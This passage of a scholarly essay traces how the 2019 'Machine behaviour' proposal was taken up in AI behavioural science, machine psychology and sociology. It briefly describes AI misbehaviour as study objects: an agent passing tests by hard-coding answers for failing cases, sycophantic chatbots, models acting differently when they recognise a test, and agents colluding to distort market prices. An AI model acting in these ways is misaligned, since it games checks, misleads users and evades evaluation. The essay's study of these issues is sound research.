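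The closest thing to a reply in the *Nature* paper is its advice to avoid "excessive anthropomorphism and zoomorphism", or treating machines too much like people or animals. One Twitter user mocked this advice for appearing in a review that "reads like a political manifesto". The advice also answers a different objection, since people who anthropomorphise see too much mind in a machine, whereas a behaviourist declines to look inside.

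"Machine behaviour" answers the charge of behaviourism better elsewhere in its text. It makes mechanism one of its four questions and points out that scientists can dissect and modify AI systems more thoroughly than many living ones. A strict behaviourist would not study mechanism, so the charge fails against the *Nature* text. The paper does invite the charge by saying that computer scientists are "typically not trained behaviourists", where Rahwan and colleagues presumably meant behavioural scientists.

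The charge is stronger against the 2018 *Nautilus* essay, which let researchers set internal mechanisms aside, and against some of the paper's admirers. In posts collected by Altmetric, a German user wrote that studying AI from outside is enough to understand it, without opening the black box. Several people shared this. Another reader planned to present machine behaviour as "an important alternative to XAI" (explainable AI).

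Three years later, Lanovaz (2022) proposed an openly behaviourist programme in *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior*, which does not cite the 2019 paper. He wants to add machines to behaviour analysis, the discipline that grew out of Skinner's work. He argues that a machine's internal state "should remain the realm of engineers", just as the brain belongs to physiologists. He sketches an experiment on a robot chatbot that can see and hear. The experimenter first says a made-up word at set times with a neutral face, then repeats the procedure but smiles whenever the robot moves or speaks within two seconds of the word. If the robot has been programmed to treat smiles as rewards, it should start responding to the word.

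Lanovaz also responds to the worry about anthropomorphism, arguing that terms such as "reinforcement" can be used for a child, a rat or a robot because they describe how the surroundings affect behaviour and imply nothing about inner mechanisms. Such terms work well for describing behaviour but less well for predicting it. For example, two robots could learn to greet only people, one by recognising faces and the other by recognising voices, and they would behave differently in a silent room.

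He admits that he has no answer on liability. In one of his examples, a care home robot talks to the residents but ignores the staff, who find this disconcerting. A behaviour analyst retrains it through rewards, and an engineer copies the result to other robots. If a machine trained this way later does harm, the trainer might be responsible, as well as the owner and the designer.

### Agents, political outcomes and layers

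In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "agent". In the mechanistic sense, an agent is anything that represents its surroundings, has goals for those surroundings and can act on them, so a simple robot qualifies. In the volitional sense, which Dai takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, an agent has purposes of its own and cares what kind of being it becomes. Taylor's example is a computer that calculates a payroll. If someone ran the same program tomorrow to calculate pi, the machine would be calculating pi, because the purpose belongs to its users.

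Dai was writing about research that puts moral dilemmas to language models, and does not cite the 2019 paper. The distinction still helps the paper's case, because its "actors" need no purposes of their own. Dai also argues that even a mechanistic agent can't bear moral responsibility without control over the outcome, and that a model which writes "action A is better" has not thereby done A. This last point is weaker now that models take actions as well as write about them. Dai's point that there is no obvious penalty by which anyone could hold a model to account still applies.

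Dai proposes treating AI instead as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting aims contest what to build and how to use it. For example, using machine translation in place of human translators led to serious failures in asylum cases. Dai would ask who made the decisions that allowed this and how the people subject to such systems could gain more power over them. For the three-inch shift, that would mean asking who decided on it in the carmaker's meetings and how the cyclists, who never agreed to it, could gain more power over such decisions.

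Joshua Bongard, one of the 23 authors, moved in the opposite direction. In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), he and Levin cite and build on the 2019 paper, arguing that no sharp line separates machines from living things. They reject, for instance, the idea that people design machines whereas life evolves. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random designs, scores them, replaces the worst with altered copies of the best, and repeats. Bongard, Levin and their colleagues used one to design clusters of frog skin and heart cells that move by themselves.

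Their definition of a machine includes domesticated animals, because people have deliberately changed how these animals look and behave. By that definition, the dog that bites someone in the *Nature* paper is a machine, and its breeders may share the blame.

This comes closest to defending the Konstanz wording, but it falls short because in most such cases a person still writes the rule that scores the designs, and the frog cells needed a surgeon. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper, in which Bongard and his co-authors called the behaviour of machines "fundamentally different" from that of animals and humans.

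The most direct response to the paper came in July 2026, in Zhang, Zhang and Sun's *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*. They credit Rahwan's group with establishing that AI systems deserve study as "behavioral actors with engineering substrates", a more careful phrase than the original because it acknowledges the engineering. They complain that research on machine behaviour identifies what a system does but gives less guidance on where the behaviour originates.

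They divide the sources of a system's behaviour into two layers. The foundational layer includes the system's architecture, its memory and what it has learned to represent. The modulation layer includes its assigned role, its objectives, its interactions and the rules that govern it. To find the source of a behaviour, researchers change the prompts, roles, objectives or rules. A behaviour that persists probably comes from the foundational layer, and one that changes probably comes from the modulation layer. The distinction matters for repairs because if a medical AI serves some patients worse due to patterns it absorbed in training, a rule about its outputs could make it look compliant without removing the cause.

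Zhang and colleagues propose this framework without testing it, but the car example suggests how it could be tested. Engineers could give cyclists' safety more weight in the car's objective. If just as many cyclists died afterwards, the car might be failing to detect them. If deaths fell, the old objective was probably the cause, and the next step would be to find out from the company who had set it.

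## How research on language models took up the label

The machines in the 2019 paper were mostly things like news feeds, trading programs and driverless cars, which can't answer questions. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text, can answer questions, so researchers can give them the same written tests as people. For this reason, most researchers who applied the label to LLMs borrowed more from psychology than from ethology. They mostly dropped Tinbergen's questions about function and evolution, which involve studying companies and markets.

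### From ethology to psychology

Psychology had a place in machine behaviour from the start. Rahwan and colleagues cite *Psychlab* (2018), by Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues at DeepMind, who built a simulated psychology laboratory inside a 3D video game. Humans and AI agents both play from a first-person view, so both can take classic tests of vision, such as spotting a change in a display or tracking several moving objects. The team tested UNREAL, a DeepMind agent. Based on the results, they gave it a crude version of the fovea, the part of the human eye that sees most sharply, and it became considerably better at both the tests and ordinary game tasks. DeepMind was therefore still studying its own machine, partly to improve it, which is the arrangement Rahwan and colleagues complained about.

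In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff (2023) proposed what he called a new field, in which researchers treat LLMs as participants in psychology experiments. He described machine behaviour as "akin" to his own concept, and thought Rahwan's group had turned to ethology because researchers can't study most AI systems through language. Since researchers can study LLMs that way, he argued, language-based tests could "augment or replace comparatively simpler methods from ethology".

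This view is at least half wrong about the debt to ethology. The 2019 paper mainly took a list of questions from Tinbergen, and not all of them are easier to answer when the machine can talk. A researcher could ask a chatbot that flatters its users ten thousand questions and still not know whether its maker keeps the flattery because it brings users back.

Hagendorff also took what he called a behaviourist perspective, which looks at how outputs vary with prompts and leaves the model's architecture aside. The charge of behaviourism therefore fits his paper, though it fails against the *Nature* text. He also recommended asking models about themselves, which is unusual for a behaviourist. Researchers can run questionnaires in large numbers because software can score closed questions automatically, but he expected interviews with models to be too unreliable.

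Hagendorff wrote a longer version with seven co-authors, none of whom worked on the 2019 paper. It covers mechanism and development, including how a model learns from examples in its prompt and how the makeup of its training data affects that learning. It also suggests repeating the same tests as models develop. This would record how models change, which is close to the evolutionary question, but it wouldn't explain why developers kept one trait and dropped another.

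By 2024 the description of the field had changed to match. *MacBehaviour* (2024), which presents a software package for running experiments on LLMs, cites Rahwan and colleagues but describes machine behaviour as inspired by psychology's focus on "observable responses to structured stimuli". That description no longer mentions animals. Obradovich, one of the three who conceived the 2019 paper, also began studying LLMs. Hagendorff's survey of early work includes a 2023 study by Johnson and Obradovich of altruism and self-interest in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

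### The agendas of 2025 and 2026

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, sets out a research programme. It was written by sixteen researchers, nearly all at Tsinghua University in Beijing and none from the 2019 group. The paper names the 2019 paper among its foundations, but classes it with works that are "largely conceptual or programmatic", and aims to organise later findings. It sorts these into studies of single agents, of several agents, and of agents with humans, which are the three scales of the 2019 paper.

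They draw their explanations from theories of human conduct instead of from Tinbergen. Their main one, social cognitive theory, explains what people do by their traits, their surroundings and the feedback they get. It can cover much of a behaviour's mechanism and development, but it doesn't explain why a company would keep the behaviour. Their studies of groups mostly take place in simulations, such as a virtual village whose AI inhabitants organised a Valentine's Day party.

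Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus memory, planning and tools. They compare the model to a brain, which makes action possible but doesn't determine what the action will be. This is a reason against testing bare models with prompts, yet much of their evidence on individual agents comes from such tests, including one of whether GPT-4 matches people's judgments of how typical something is of a category.

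A different group published *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), which grew out of a workshop in spring 2025. Its lead authors include Matthew Jackson, a Stanford economist and one of the 23. *AI Behavioral Science* has three themes: assessing what AI does, using AI to study people, and studying people and AI together. It notes that the "prominent paper on machine behavior" overlaps with the first.

This research takes its methods largely from economics. Researchers ask a model to divide a sum of money, take a gamble or choose whether to cooperate with a partner. They then work out what goal would best explain the choices, for example some weighting of the model's own payoff against the partner's. This goal is a compact description of the choices, whether or not the model has it, and researchers can check its predictions about other games. Whether the description holds beyond the situations and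 prompts they used is an open question.

*AI Behavioral Science* also notes that many of the systems shaping what people see come from for-profit companies that don't bear the costs they impose on others. This point is closer to the 2019 idea of function than anything in machine psychology, but the paper raises it more as a reason to worry about the effects on people than as an explanation of why the systems behave as they do.

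*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook for a graduate course by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, also took up the label. Its chapter on behaviour opens with the 2019 definition, including the phrase "a class of actors". The chapter also keeps the comparison with ethology, using it to argue for studying a system's internal workings together with its environment. The rest of the chapter covers politeness, empathy, strategic games, reasoning about other minds, and moral judgement. Although the book is about agents, van Duijn and colleagues note that studies of strategic behaviour typically use models that have no tools and receive a script as their prompt. Later chapters cover groups of LLMs and simulated societies.

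Language model research under the "machine behaviour" label relies mostly on laboratory prompts, while algorithm auditors still do most field studies of deployed systems. This is probably in large part because prompting is more convenient. Anyone can send a model a thousand prompts in an afternoon, but studying a deployed system may require a company's data.

The chapter also shows that a model's answers can be misleading. In a game where two players prefer different concerts but would rather go together than apart, people usually take turns. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every round. When researchers asked, it could predict the other player's turn-taking, but it didn't act on the prediction until they prompted it to predict before each move.

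### What models say about themselves and what they do

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether models act as they describe themselves, using two questionnaires written for people. One measures the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other measures self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals.

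The study first compared six small models that had only learned to predict text with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three sets of standing instructions and three randomness settings. The further training made models describe themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. It also reduced the variability of their answers by 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation. Judged by their questionnaire answers alone, these models had acquired something like a stable personality.

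Next came behaviour. Twelve instruction-trained models, the six small ones and six large ones, did four tasks adapted from psychology:

- To measure risk-taking, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties.
- To measure social bias, they paired words for two social groups, such as typically white and typically black names, with good or bad attributes.
- To measure honesty, they answered factual questions, half of them with made-up entities added, and stated their confidence twice. One score compared the first statement with their accuracy, and another compared the two statements with each other.
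- To measure sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion attached.

Studies of people provide expected links between traits and these tasks. Extraverts, for instance, tend to take more risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The smaller LLaMA and Qwen models matched the human direction 43% to 50% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64%, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3 235B 82%, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly better than chance.

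Han and colleagues then told the models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt, and tested which scores predicted whether a model had received that instruction. Self-reported agreeableness predicted it strongly, with coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4, where zero would mean no predictive value. The coefficients for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. An instruction to be self-controlled produced similar results. Self-reported self-control clearly predicted the instruction (2.2 to 2.9), but risk-taking did not reliably predict it (−0.14 to 0.20).

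The percentages for individual models are weaker evidence than they look. They come from comparing repeated runs of one model, whereas findings about human personality come from comparing different people. Training had already made the model's self-descriptions consistent, so the scores varied too little to predict much. The experiment with instructions avoids this problem because the self-descriptions changed a lot, and behaviour still barely changed.

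This implies that a model's answers to human questionnaires measure how it describes itself. That can be useful to know, since users ask chatbots to describe themselves, but it is a poor guide to how the model behaves. A developer can better test whether an assistant gives in to its users by having users disagree with it than by asking it how agreeable it is. Hagendorff favours questionnaires because they are easy to run in bulk, but that doesn't help if they don't measure the behaviour being studied.

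The experiment included no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the three models that best matched human patterns were all large, so the gap may be narrower in current systems. The tasks were also written exercises with nothing at stake, such as turning over imaginary cards, so the experiment doesn't show how these models behave when they are handling someone's money.

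### Objections to the tests

A test built for people may measure something else in a model. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that such experiments assume a subject with a body, beliefs and a self that persists through time. In their main example, children hear a story in which Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. A child who says Maxi will look in the blue cupboard understands that he has a false belief. Some LLMs also pass, but the story and its answer appear widely online. When researchers changed the logic of such stories, for example by making the containers transparent, the models did much worse.

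One reply is to write new tests. ToMBench, for instance, has 2,860 questions written from scratch in English and Chinese. This deals with memorised answers, but a model could still solve a new question without understanding minds. Hagendorff and his later co-authors reply that psychological terms can help to explain a model's behaviour even if nobody can point to a matching part of the network, and that the same is true of people. They call such explanations "thick descriptions", a term from ethnography, although their own approach does not involve fieldwork.

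That reply works only if the term fits the behaviour, and sometimes it doesn't. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study of *taarof*, the Persian custom of ritual offers and refusals, in which a standard measure rated 84.5% of a model's replies as polite, but only 41.7% were culturally correct.

Results also shift with wording and from one model to the next. One study found that rude prompts tend to make models perform worse, and another found that they made GPT-4o perform slightly better. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that when small changes of wording greatly changed the meaning, models' answers diverged from people's. This included CENTAUR, a model trained on human answers from psychology experiments. They conclude that researchers must check models against people for every new use.

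Differences between models and people are a serious problem for anyone who wants LLMs to stand in for human participants. They are less of a problem for machine behaviour, where such a difference is itself a finding. Sensitivity to trivial changes in a question, such as a moved comma, is more serious for the field because it can make a finding disappear. Researchers usually respond by testing many versions of each question and reporting how much the answers vary. Results still go out of date, so a claim about "LLMs" should name the model and the date.

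A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The behavioural agendas offer little evidence on this, although *AI Behavioral Science* comes close to the problem when it lists "no natural framing" and "multiple latent behavioral modes" among the difficulties of measuring the newest models. If a model has several ways of behaving and no prompt is neutral, it may behave differently in a laboratory test than in ordinary use. Varying the wording won't help if every version looks like a test. Observing systems in ordinary use would help, so this research needs the field studies that have mostly dropped out of it.

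Realistic environments are a partial substitute. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes a tool that intercepts web pages on their way to an AI agent and changes details such as a product's price or rating. The agent shops as usual, and researchers can see which details affect its choices. In the paper's experiments, agents were far more sensitive to these details than human shoppers were.

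The remaining objection is that behaviour may not reveal its cause. Cherep and colleagues start from a version of this problem. Suppose two agents are each asked to fix a bug in a program, and success means that the program passes its tests. If one agent fixes the underlying fault and the other only writes in the right answers for the cases that had failed, both get full marks.

In their notation, π<sub>A</sub> and π<sub>B</sub> are the two agents' strategies, *M* is the success score, and φ is the property that matters, here whether the repair is sound. The score is not enough to identify the property when the agents score the same, *M*(π<sub>A</sub>) = *M*(π<sub>B</sub>), but differ in the property, φ(π<sub>A</sub>) ≠ φ(π<sub>B</sub>). A behavioural test adds a measure *B*, taken from the agents' actions, that differs whenever φ differs. For the bug repair, *B* might be the size and structure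 of the code changes.

This describes what a good test would achieve, but not how to tell whether a test is good. Nobody can observe φ directly, and two agents that differ in φ could still take the same actions. Interpretability could help with such cases because it examines the model's internals. Cherep and colleagues call it complementary: a behavioural test finds a pattern, and interpretability researchers then work out how the model produces it. They also conclude from the history of behaviourism that looking only at inputs and outputs limits understanding, a position closer to the *Nature* paper than to the first version of machine psychology.

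Cherep and Maes work at the MIT Media Lab, where Rahwan and his colleagues wrote the 2019 proposal, but their paper draws directly on Tinbergen and doesn't cite the proposal. They also leave out much of what Rahwan's group included, because they class credit-scoring models as static systems that only turn an input into an output. They mention Tinbergen's question about lineage, but their own plans concern sequences of actions, test environments and groups of agents, not how designs pass from one product to the next.

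### Sociologists and criminologists

Sociologists paid more attention to people. In 2024 Tsvetkova, Yasseri and two co-authors proposed a "new sociology of humans and machines", arguing that neither human nor machine behaviour alone explains what happens when the two interact. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) treat machine behaviour as a complement to science and technology studies (STS), and they include field studies and case studies among their methods. Carrigan had wanted roughly this broader range of methods in 2019.

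One experiment they describe, which Rahwan, Bonnefon and Crandall helped to run, shows why people's interpretations matter. Participants repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner who was either a human or a bot. The researchers told some participants the truth about which it was and lied to others. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but the advantage vanished when participants knew they were playing a bot, an effect the researchers could not have found by testing the bot alone.

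Bülbül (2026), in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, starts from the 2019 call but wants to study how AI agents interact with each other. His main evidence is a 2025 experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in which LLMs repeatedly interacted and settled on shared names for things without central instruction. The group developed biases that no single model had shown at the start, and a large enough committed minority could switch everyone to a different name. Bülbül calls such a pattern an "artificial social fact", but warns against treating the agents as people. The experiment is a good example of the collective scale in the 2019 framework, though it too was done in a laboratory.

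Criminology took the least from the 2019 paper. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, cites it in passing, listing machine behaviour among several new fields concerned with how people live with technology. He argues that criminologists should see AI agents as more than tools, drawing on Steve Woolgar's 1985 call for a sociology of machines and on actor-network theory, the approach associated with Bruno Latour that gives people and things equal weight in explaining society. Both belong to the tradition of science and technology studies (STS), which "Machine behaviour" did not cite. Machines can therefore be called actors without using ideas from ethology, and some STS scholars had been doing something similar for decades.

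Campedelli divides bad conduct by AI agents into deviant, unlawful and criminal. Two agents act deviantly if they jointly distort prices in an online market without breaking any rule. Agents act unlawfully if they breach privacy regulations, and criminally if they commit fraud. He asks whether theories of crime written for humans will explain any of this conduct, but does not answer the question.

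Rahwan has moved towards studying culture. In 2023 he co-wrote "Machine culture" with Bonnefon, Richard McElreath (another of the 23), Joel Leibo (the lead author of *Psychlab*) and others. By Bülbül's account, "Machine culture" argues that machines can alter how cultural traits vary, spread and survive. This returns to the evolutionary question and extends it to human culture. In Go, for example, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that went against centuries of advice, and human players have since learned new strategies from such programs.
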